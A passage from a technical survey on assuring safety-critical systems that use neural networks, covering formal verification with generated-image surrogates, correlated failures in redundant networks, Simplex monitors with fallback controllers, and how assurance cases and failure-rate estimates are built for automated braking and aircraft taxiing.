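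Even without latents, the images cause most of the remaining overestimation (67% to 78% on average). The researchers therefore split the starting states according to what affects the controller. They try halving a cell of starting states along each variable, simulate one run from the middle of each half, and compare the controller's commands along the two runs. They then split the cell along the variable with the largest difference. On CartPole with all four variables free, this left 8% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when they halved every variable. On a braking problem with four variables, 56% remained undecided.

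### Stochastic world models

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) brings back latents but gives them a physical meaning. In its model for the color version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over the whole range therefore shows that, in the model, the car is safe at every altitude of the sun. The analysis allows the sun to jump to a different altitude at every step, which is unrealistic, but the proof still covers the case where the sun stays constant.

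The model first builds a stack of picture-like layers from the state alone. The latent z then rescales and shifts each layer h as a whole, giving

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. A second adjustment of this kind acts on the finished picture. The state therefore determines where things are, and the sun changes how they look. This keeps the model easy to analyze, but it also restricts what the sun can do. It can make patterns stronger or weaker, but it can't slide a shadow across the road.

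Akinwande and colleagues trained the color model on simulated drives in which they recorded each image together with the sun's altitude. The model has fewer than 29,000 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train.

Their verification procedure treats each of the 10,000 cells separately and goes on to the next method only if the cell is still open:

1. Simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting states and latents. If any run ends in a collision, recheck it with higher precision and mark the whole cell as unsafe.
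2. Run a forward analysis and tune its linear bounds.
3. Split the cell into smaller pieces, usually up to 6 × 6, and analyze each piece.
4. Unroll several steps into one calculation.
5. Run the first steps forward and the rest backward from the collision, as in FABRIC.

The complete grayscale result in the table uses the GAN of Cai and colleagues, so it demonstrates the verification procedure rather than the new world model.

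| Version and surrogate | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Open | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Of the 3,868 grayscale cells that the earlier method had left open, 3,867 turned out to be safe and one unsafe. The gap therefore came almost entirely from weakness in the earlier analysis. Working backward produced 3,774 of the proofs. Analyzing several steps at once contributed only three, and the researchers don't yet know why. Nearly all the computing time, about 1,030 GPU-hours, went into these 3,868 cells.

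The procedure has settled just over 80% of the cells in the color version, and it has not yet analyzed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The GAN for the color version was too large for the verification problem to fit in their GPU's memory, so the small world model made this result possible.

They also replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention layers, with a simpler convolutional one. Like the lower control rate, this change made the system easier to verify but worse. With a budget of 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells using the convolutional network and 10 using an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's distance estimates were off by 17 centimeters on average, compared with 38 for the convolutional one.

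The benchmark is also easier than its size suggests. In its equations, the car slows by 2.53 meters per second squared even without a braking command, and by 7.93 at full braking. At full braking from 20 meters per second, it needs about 26 meters to stop. For about 32% of combinations of distance and speed, the car can't stop in time even if it brakes fully from the start. For nearly 40%, it stops in time even if the networks never brake. The camera affects whether the car stops in time only in the remaining 30% or so. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe, which is fewer than the number where the car needs no braking command and shows how loose the earlier enclosures were.

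Finally, Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that their results are immune to rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

### From generated images to real ones

All these proofs are about systems with a surrogate in place of the camera. If g(x, z) is the generated image for state x and latents z, and C(·) is the command that the networks issue for an image, then a proof carries over to the real system under this condition:

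In every state x that the system can reach and every permitted environment e, the command C(P(x, e)) equals C(g(x, z)) for some permitted z.

The generated images only have to lead to the same commands as the real ones, not match them pixel by pixel. Small differences in the commands are also acceptable if engineers can bound them. If every real command lies within some distance η of a command for a generated image, engineers can widen the commands by η in the analysis and repeat the proof. But η has to hold for every image in the operational set, which nobody could define, so the surrogate only moves that difficulty to the justification of η.

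Researchers instead measure fidelity on images they held out of training. Akinwande and colleagues report two measures. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares patterns of light and dark in small windows, and a value of 1 means the images are identical.

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
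|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, color | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, color | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The world models scored better than the GANs in every comparison, though the braking comparison may favor them. Their training images came from the same collection as the test images, while the GANs' training data is unpublished and may have looked different. The taxiing comparison favors the simplified GAN, which learned indirectly from the test images, but it still scored worse.

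The only benchmark with a complete proof has the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table. An RMSE of 0.186 is 47 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values. Even the color world model's error of 0.118 is 30 steps, 15 times the distance that a typical robustness proof covers. Engineers therefore can't close the gap by proving that the network is robust around each generated image.

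A low average error would not be enough either. The surrogate could reproduce a 32-by-32-pixel grayscale image perfectly except for a missing distant pedestrian, who covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.5. The RMSE would be √(4 × 0.25/1,024), or about 0.031, slightly better than the best result in the table.

Geng and colleagues also compare commands and trajectories, which are closer to what the condition requires. Their results show that pixel errors can be very misleading. On Mountain Car, training without the second goal gave a slightly lower image error but a command error more than 13 times as large. A surrogate can also fit the commands too closely. When the second goal had a very high weight, the commands stayed accurate but the images deteriorated. Such a surrogate imitates the camera's effect on one particular controller, so engineers could not rely on it after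 retraining that controller.

All of these measures are averages over samples, but a proof needs a bound that holds in every case. Statistical methods can provide a weaker guarantee. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the color errors in images rendered from Gaussian splats at new viewpoints. Geng and colleagues suggest bounding the difference between real and simulated trajectories in a similar way, but leave this to future work. A proof that relied on such a bound would hold with a certain probability, under the usual conditions on how engineers collect the samples.

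In these studies, the "real" images also come from simulators. A claim about an actual car needs one argument that the surrogate matches the simulator and another that the simulator matches the road. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces.

Failures found in the surrogate system are easier to transfer to the real system than proofs are. If the analysis finds a collision, engineers can recreate the same distance, speed and sunlight in a simulator or on a test track and check whether the real system also collides. A surrogate can therefore help engineers choose what to test even when it is too inaccurate to support a safety claim.

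### What remains out of reach

The braking benchmark has two state variables, one obstacle and images with at most 3,072 inputs. Luo and Liu shrink their aircraft photographs from 6.9 million values each to 64 by 64 pixels. Cai and colleagues expect higher resolution, more state variables, more latents and surrogates that generate video to require better methods. Current surrogates generate each image separately, so they don't suit networks that use the motion between images.

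Traffic is harder still, because adding one moving vehicle to the braking problem adds at least four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for direction. With 100 ranges per variable, the number of cells rises from 10,000 to a trillion. At the grayscale benchmark's average of about 0.1 GPU-hours per cell, the analysis would take around 100 billion GPU-hours. Splitting cells only where necessary would reduce this, but every further road user adds more state variables, as well as latents for its appearance. The analysis would also need a model of how other drivers react to the car.

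More computing power would not extend the proof to objects missing from the training data. The color world model was trained on simulated drives toward a single stationary obstacle on one map. It never generates a pedestrian, so the proof does not apply to any drive in which one appears.

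## Redundant networks, monitors and fallback controllers

No method described so far can prove that a camera network detects every pedestrian. Engineers can instead try to keep the system safe when the network fails. They can add a second network in the hope that the two rarely fail together, or let a simpler controller take over when the learned one becomes dangerous. Both designs lose much of their value if a single cause can make both a component and its backup fail.

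### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose two networks each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either network detects a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. But if the second network also misses 5% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, this happens 5 times in a million encounters, or 500 times as often.

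For two equally reliable networks, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the approximation

joint failure rate ≈ ρp + p²,

where p is the failure rate of each network and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. When p is small, ρ is nearly the same as the share of one network's failures that the other has too. For p = 1 in 10,000, the formula gives:

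| Correlation | Joint failures per million | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 times |
| 0.05 | 5 | 20 times |
| 0.25 | 25 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 60 | 1.7 times |

The improvement can never exceed 1/ρ, however reliable the networks are. A system that brakes whenever either network detects something also brakes for both networks' false alarms, so some designs use three networks and a majority vote.

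Independence would make testing much easier too. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct evidence of better-than-human perception would take at least 1.5 trillion labeled frames. Two independent networks would reduce that to 52 million in the best case, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them raises it to 37 billion. To claim one joint failure in 100 million, engineers would also need to show that the correlation is no more than about 1 in 10,000. Measuring it that precisely takes hundreds of millions of samples, about as many as testing the joint failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli had already concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between separately written programs when the required reliability is extremely high.

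### Why failures coincide

The classical explanation for joint failures, which *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) credits to Eckhardt and Lee and to Littlewood and Miller, is that some inputs are hard for every network. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, and each network fails on 10% of the hard scenes and none of the others. Each network then fails on one scene in 10,000. If their failures on any given hard scene are independent, two networks fail together on one scene in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent across all scenes. This happens even if the networks have nothing in common.

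Let θ(x) be the probability that a network built for the task fails on input x. The failure rate of one network is the average of θ. The joint failure rate of two is the average of θ², which equals the square of that average plus the variance of θ. Two networks therefore fail together more often when the inputs vary more in difficulty.

Anything the networks share can make this worse. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail for the same reason. If the networks' training data contain no wheelchairs, both may fail to recognize one. Networks that start from the same pretrained model can inherit the same defect. Dirt on a lens affects every network that uses the camera. Separate sensors help when glare blinds a camera but a radar keeps working. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software faults such as frozen frames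 and delays can corrupt the data before the system combines it, and that bad weather can interact with wear inside a sensor.

Ordinary code can also be a common cause of failure. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a satellite catalogue in which two checking procedures imported the same table of constants. Their results for a status code could never differ, so comparing them could not reveal an error in the table.

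### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of independence, and it used ordinary programs. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote the same program without discussing it with one another. The program decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

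Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a line. They looked for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. The shared faults that the researchers analyzed first all involved programs from both universities.

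Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They cautioned that they had tested only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it had involved.

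The main result held up when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

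Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of all single-program failures, and two good programs easily outvote it. Voting did not remove the mistakes that programs shared, and the number of failures at the 95th percentile hardly changed, from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups.

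### How often neural networks err together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured ρ for pairs of small image classifiers, one set trained on handwritten letters and the other on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Difference between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random training only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
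| Data, architecture and method of initialization | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Separate training data helped somewhat, but a different architecture made almost no difference. With everything separate, each letter network was wrong about 10.4% of the time. The exact version of the formula gives about 6.5% for the share of letters that both networks got wrong, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

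The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. It was at least 0.96 on the more confident half of the letters, even with separate data, and below 0.3 on the least confident eighth. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous or mislabeled images. Still, when both networks are confident, the second will hardly ever correct a mistake by the first.

The architectures in this experiment differed by only one layer. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared more varied methods on CIFAR-10. The errors of two convolutional networks were highly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of simpler networks, decision-tree methods and logistic regression. So using a different method can reduce shared errors more than adding a layer. But the simpler methods are usually much worse at recognizing photographs, which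 limits their use as a backup. Li, Sarna and Lin also fine-tuned eight language models to classify financial news and found correlated errors across more of the models.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the benefit of voting by "redundancy effectiveness", the reliability gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if failures were independent. For two equally reliable networks of which only one has to be right, the corresponding share is 1 − ρ, or 42% for the letter networks with everything separate. Such a measure can be too reassuring for very reliable systems. In the pedestrian example with ρ = 0.05, it is 95% even though joint failures are 500 times as frequent as under independence.

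### What diversity achieves

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make different mistakes, by penalizing each one for favoring the other's wrong answers. With the strongest penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, raising the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point from 93.5%.

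Different views of the same object reduced the correlation much more. Five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The comparison with letters is imperfect because each network was also less accurate on the digits.

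Real cameras, laser scanners and radars differ from one another more than five views of a digit do, and the experiment does not show how strongly these sensors' errors correlate. In theory, sensors with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. If a camera fails only at night and a laser scanner only in fog, they fail together only on foggy nights. Where fog forms only by day, they would never fail together.

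Redundant networks can still be useful when their failures are partly correlated. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that a vote weighted by confidence and reliability reduced severe misclassifications and can help even against deliberately altered images. At a correlation of 0.25, a second channel makes joint failures about a quarter as frequent as single failures, which is a substantial improvement for a car but far less than the 10,000-fold gain that independence would provide.

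### Ensembles in a verifier

A verifier can treat a group of networks, called an ensemble, as one large network. The average of several ReLU networks' scores is the output of a single ReLU network that contains them side by side. If every member is verified to give the right label throughout a set of inputs, the average also gives the right label there, because that label has the highest score in every member.

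If a system needs only one of its two networks to be correct, a verifier can search for an input on which both are wrong. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this joint query. Suppose that the input x lies between 0 and 1, that the first network is wrong only below 0.2, and that the second is wrong only above 0.8. Each network fails verification on its own, but the pair passes because no input makes both wrong.

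Like other joint queries, this one can take much longer to solve than separate queries. The proof also doesn't establish how often both networks fail on the road, so engineers still need test data to estimate ρ.

### Comparing two networks during operation

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that using two networks justifies a higher assurance level than either would receive alone. The system reads airport signs from camera images and is meant to support warnings or automatic braking while an aircraft taxis. Different people developed the two networks, using different architectures and programming languages. One network was trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane.

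A monitor passes on the first network's output only if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place. The overlap between their bounding boxes must be at least 32% of the total area the boxes cover, so two boxes of equal size pass if they share about half their area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

The paper reports how closely the boxes agree, but not how often both networks are wrong about the same sign, and the monitor cannot detect a mistake that both make. Both could plausibly fail for the same reason, because both sets of images follow one list of requirements. That list names three airports and four times of day, none of them night.

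Even when the monitor detects a disagreement, it can't determine which network is right, so the system needs a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that had one. Swedish State Railways ran two signaling programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected if two programs disagreed for long enough, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. A car in fast traffic has no equally simple response, since it may need several seconds of correct driving before it can stop.

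### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a learned controller with a simple, verified fallback controller that takes over when a monitor detects danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces the architecture to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. The learned controller does not need to be verified, because the safety proof holds whatever commands it issues.

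As with the control envelope for vertical avoidance, the proof relies on a set of recoverable states. From each one, the fallback has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. The system has to start in this set. The monitor may accept a learned command only if the command keeps the system in the set; otherwise, the fallback acts.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle illustrates what this requires. Suppose that it travels at v = 20 meters per second, that the fallback brakes at b = 8 meters per second squared, and that up to τ = 0.5 seconds can pass before the brakes act. The car needs

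vτ + v²/(2b) = 10 + 25 = 35 meters

to stop. The guarantee has three conditions:

1. **The monitor sees the danger.** It has to detect the obstacle while it is still more than 35 meters away. If it overestimates the distance by 5 meters, it may switch 5 meters too late.
2. **The switch comes in time.** If the delay is a full second instead of half a second, the car needs 45 meters. If the learned controller accelerates during the delay, it needs even more.
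3. **The fallback is safe from there.** On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 meters per second squared, the car needs 60 meters. It also has to be safe where it stops, which rules out a railroad crossing.

### When the monitor relies on learned perception

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes an automated parking system with an emergency brake that activates when a neural object detector reports an obstacle within a critical distance. The brake can correct a bad path, but it provides no redundancy against missed pedestrians, because it doesn't activate if the detector misses one.

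Learned perception can also break the other two conditions. If a detector first recognizes a pedestrian at 25 meters, a correct rule for braking at 35 meters takes effect too late. In Tempe, Uber's software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A fallback that steers around obstacles instead of stopping depends on perception to find free space, so a missed object could make the fallback cause the collision.

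Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose calculating a confidence score for the detector during operation. Their model combines evidence about the data, the network and its testing with current conditions such as rain, fog and light. A low score can indicate that the car has entered conditions in which the detector is unreliable, but the score can't show that the detector has missed a pedestrian in good weather.

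### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by members of the same group, uses no neural network in its monitor. The monitor detects obstacles by applying a geometric algorithm to laser-scanner data. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high. Here, k and b are constants that depend on the sensor and the settings.

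For example, if k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 meters, an obstacle 0.7 meters high is certain to be detected from 50 meters away, but one 0.4 meters high only from 20 meters. With the braking and delay from the example above, the guarantee would hold at speeds up to about 25 meters per second if all obstacles were at least 0.7 meters high, but only up to about 14 meters per second if some were as low as 0.4 meters.

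Perception Simplex can also be too cautious, because it doesn't know where the lanes are and may stop for an object in the next one. Synergistic Simplex adds two links to reduce unnecessary stops:

- The learned layer tells the safety layer where the lanes are. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes.
- When the safety layer rejects a command, it first sends its constraints to the learned layer and asks for a new plan. It overrides the learned layer only if the new plan also fails the check.

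A safety layer normally may not use unverified information from a network. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer can use the lanes a network detects and keep its original guarantee, provided that lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection. That guarantee covers only faults in learned obstacle detection. They prohibit the safety layer from using any earlier stage that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable both that detector and the safety layer's own.

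In the proof, independence means only that neither function uses the other's output, so their failures can still coincide. In the experiments, the same end-to-end network detects lanes and obstacles from the same sensors, so fog could affect both. If the network misses an obstacle and also places the lane wrongly, the safety layer may treat that obstacle as harmless. When both functions fail and each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to the next stage, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the probability of unsafe behavior is 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with the lane link, and 75% without a safety layer. They consider simultaneous failures outside the guarantee of either design, since wrong lanes are dangerous anyway.

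They tested the lane link in the driving simulator CARLA, in clear daylight without traffic. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each combination of design and obstacle position ten times.

| Design | Collisions per run, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
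|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1.0 | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 10% | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 70% | 15.1 s |

The car did not hit the obstacle in the next lane under any design. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car never completed a route under either safety design, because each run ended when it stopped. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26%, which is too wide a range to tell much about rare failures, so the case for safety depends on the proof and its assumptions.

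The network in CARLA cannot accept constraints, so the researchers tested the replanning link separately in nuPlan, a simulator for planning software. The car completed 29 of 39 routes, usually by changing lanes before it had to brake. The researchers give no result for the same routes without the link, and they have not yet tested both links together in one vehicle.

The proof assumes working sensors, correct lanes and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues extend it to obstacles moving away from the car, but crossing traffic remains an open problem. The guarantee would therefore not have covered the pedestrian crossing the road in Tempe.

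## How an assurance case for such a system is built

After analyzing a car or aircraft with several networks, engineers may have proofs about small sets of inputs, failure rates from tests, contracts with an unproved premise, and a monitor that works only under certain conditions. An assurance case combines these into a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system has a required property. A safety case is an assurance case for safety. The developers write the case, and an authority or another assessor decides whether to accept it.

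### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in daylight". An argument is the reason a claim follows from smaller claims or from evidence, such as a test report or a proof. Each claim has a context, such as a particular software version and range of weather. An assumption is a statement the case uses without supporting it.

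Developers usually draw the case as a tree. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal splits into smaller goals. Circles contain evidence, which GSN calls solutions. Arrows with black heads connect a goal to its support, and arrows with white heads connect it to its context. A hollow diamond under a goal means that its support is incomplete.

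An extension of GSN also represents defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the case. Suppose the evidence for "the network detects pedestrians in daylight" is a test on 10,000 images. A recording of a pedestrian whom the network missed at noon is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim. If an engineer discovers that 2,000 of the test images were also in the training data, that is an undercutting defeater. The claim may still be true, but the test now gives weaker support for it.

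### From the system's hazards to each network

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues recommend analyzing the whole system before its learned components (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023). As with TaxiNet, the rest of the system determines which of a network's errors are dangerous.

The work therefore starts with identifying hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a team examines the data that pass between components and asks what would happen if a value were missing, late or wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. A wrong label from the robot's object detector could make it navigate erratically and hit the equipment it is inspecting.

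The team then draws a fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a system failure. Engineers start from a tolerable probability of system failure and try different failure probabilities for the components until they find a combination they can achieve. The tolerable probability comes from outside the tree. British rules, for example, require risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, while French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

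For each learned component, engineers can follow AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can test on a network.
3. Specify, collect and check the data, and keep some of it away from the network's developers.
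4. Train the network and test it during development.
5. Verify it independently, by testing on the withheld data or by formal proof.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

Each stage produces documents and a piece of the argument. In stage 1, a requirement might be that an object detector locates pedestrians correctly when the car is 50 meters from a crossing. In stage 2, part of this requirement becomes a rule that no box the network draws around a person may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

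AMLAS explicitly assumes that the requirements from stage 1 are correct, so the safety case for the whole system must justify them. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE, York's companion method for the whole system, as an iterative process with eight stages that derives safety requirements by analyzing the system in its environment. If a system has two networks, engineers can apply AMLAS to each, but claims about how the networks work together belong in the system's safety case.

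### A braking system with two networks

Suppose a car has an automatic braking system with two networks. The detection network reports a pedestrian's position ten times a second. The prediction network takes the last five positions and estimates the pedestrian's path over the next two seconds. Ordinary code brakes if that path comes too close to the car's. The speed and braking figures come from the Simplex example, and the other numbers are invented.

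The top goal, G1, is that the system fails to brake in time in at most 10 of 10,000 encounters with a crossing pedestrian. Its context is dry roads, daylight and speeds up to 20 meters per second. The case assumes that the hazard analysis was complete and that this failure rate is tolerable. Unnecessary braking would need its own branch of the tree.

The strategy is to argue first over the components and then over their interaction.

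| Goal | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | The detection network locates the pedestrian to within 9 cm from at least 40 m away, except in 4 of 10,000 encounters | Labeled test drives |
| G3 | Given such positions, the predicted path is within 2 m of the real one, except in 3 of 10,000 encounters | Recorded paths of pedestrians |
| G4 | The braking code and the brakes work, except in 1 of 10,000 encounters | Proof about the code, brake tests |
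| G5 | Both networks interpret the positions in the same way | Interface specification, tests with known positions |
| G6 | At most 0.7 seconds pass between the first image and braking | Delays measured on the car's computer under full load |
| G7 | The errors of both networks together stay within the margin that the braking code allows | Calculation, tests of the networks in series |
| G8 | Shared causes of failure do not invalidate the failure rates in the case | Analysis of data and sensors, tests of joint failures |
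| G9 | After an update to one network, every affected claim has new evidence | A record of which evidence used which version |

A case for a single network would need something like G2 or G3. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), each component of a system with several networks usually comes with its own safety arguments. Together, those arguments would still leave out G5 to G9.

G5 could fail if the detection network outputs positions relative to the moving car but the prediction network is designed for positions relative to the road. If the car is traveling at 20 meters per second, a person standing still ahead of it would then appear to be moving toward it at that speed. Each network could still pass its own tests, because each test set would use the same coordinates as the network it tests.

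For G6, the five images span 0.4 seconds. If running both networks takes another 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the total delay is 0.7 seconds. The car travels 14 meters in that time and needs another 25 to stop when braking at 8 meters per second squared, so the pedestrian must be at least 39 meters away in the first image. A detector designed for a half-second delay, and therefore for a distance of 35 meters, would be too late.

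G7 is the reason G2 requires such accurate positions. Suppose the detector's positions are off by half a meter, and the prediction network extends a straight line from the first position to the last. If the two errors point in opposite directions, the estimated speed is off by 1 meter per 0.4 seconds, or 2.5 meters per second. Two seconds later, the predicted position is off by 5.5 meters, more than the width of a lane. Limiting each position error to 9 centimeters reduces this to about 1 meter. The other meter of the margin allows for pedestrians who change their speed or direction.

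The failure rates in G2 to G4 add up to 8 in 10,000, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for failures of the interface or timing. This sum is a valid upper limit even if the failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one component fails never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. Shared causes matter more if engineers add a radar as a backup and multiply its failure rate by the detector's. Even without a backup, a gap in the test data, such as a lack of wheelchair users, could make the rates in both G2 and G3 too low.

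The work required by G9 depends on how engineers supported the other claims. If they showed that G3 holds for every sequence of positions with errors up to 9 centimeters, that result still applies to any new detector that meets G2. If they tested the prediction network only on the old detector's output, they have to repeat those tests with the new one. They have to measure the timing again in either case.

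Setting numerical targets is also difficult. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes deriving a target for each channel of a redundant system as an open challenge, because the channels' failures may be correlated.

### Turning evidence into a failure rate

Claims like G2 need a failure rate for real use. Dong and colleagues, a group that includes Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang, estimate the probability λ that a classifier gets the next input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into cells and calculate

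λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where λᵢ is the failure rate in cell i and Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls into that cell. Together, the Opᵢ make up the operational profile, which describes how people will actually use the system.

With three large cells, the calculation could look like this:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
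| Dusk | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Night | 1% | 2% | 0.020% |

The total is 0.038%, and more than half of it comes from the rarest condition. If the share of night inputs rises to 5% and the share of day inputs falls to 86%, the total triples to about 0.12%, although the network has not changed.

The actual method uses cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. It has four steps and makes seven assumptions, some of which the table combines.

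| Step | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Divide the inputs into cells | Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, the data reveal that distance, and smaller cells therefore have one correct label each |
| Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell | The data represent real use |
| Sample inputs in each cell and count the errors | Inputs are evenly spread within a cell, and the network beats random guessing in every cell |
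| Multiply and add | The estimates are independent, and for images, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of cells to test |

Proofs can replace the samples in the third step. If a verifier proves that the network is right on 70% of a cell, engineers can cautiously count the other 30% as failures.

The assumption about random guessing matters because many cells contain no labeled data. In those cells, Dong and colleagues take the network's most frequent answer as the correct label. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, its estimated failure rate there is zero. Beating random guessing doesn't prevent this when there are many classes. With ten classes, a network that is right 11% of the time beats random guessing, but its most frequent answer can still be wrong.

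The method's results on three sets of artificial points in a square suggest that this is a real problem.

| Data set | Cells | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, equal weights | Weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

If the test points represent real use, the ordinary test error and the weighted figure estimate the same probability. But the test error is almost ten times the weighted figure for the sparse data and only one and a half times for the dense data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures to the networks' robustness. Labeling empty cells with the network's own answers could also explain the pattern, since sparse data leave more cells empty. Engineers should not use the lower figure in a safety case until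 they have explained the gap.

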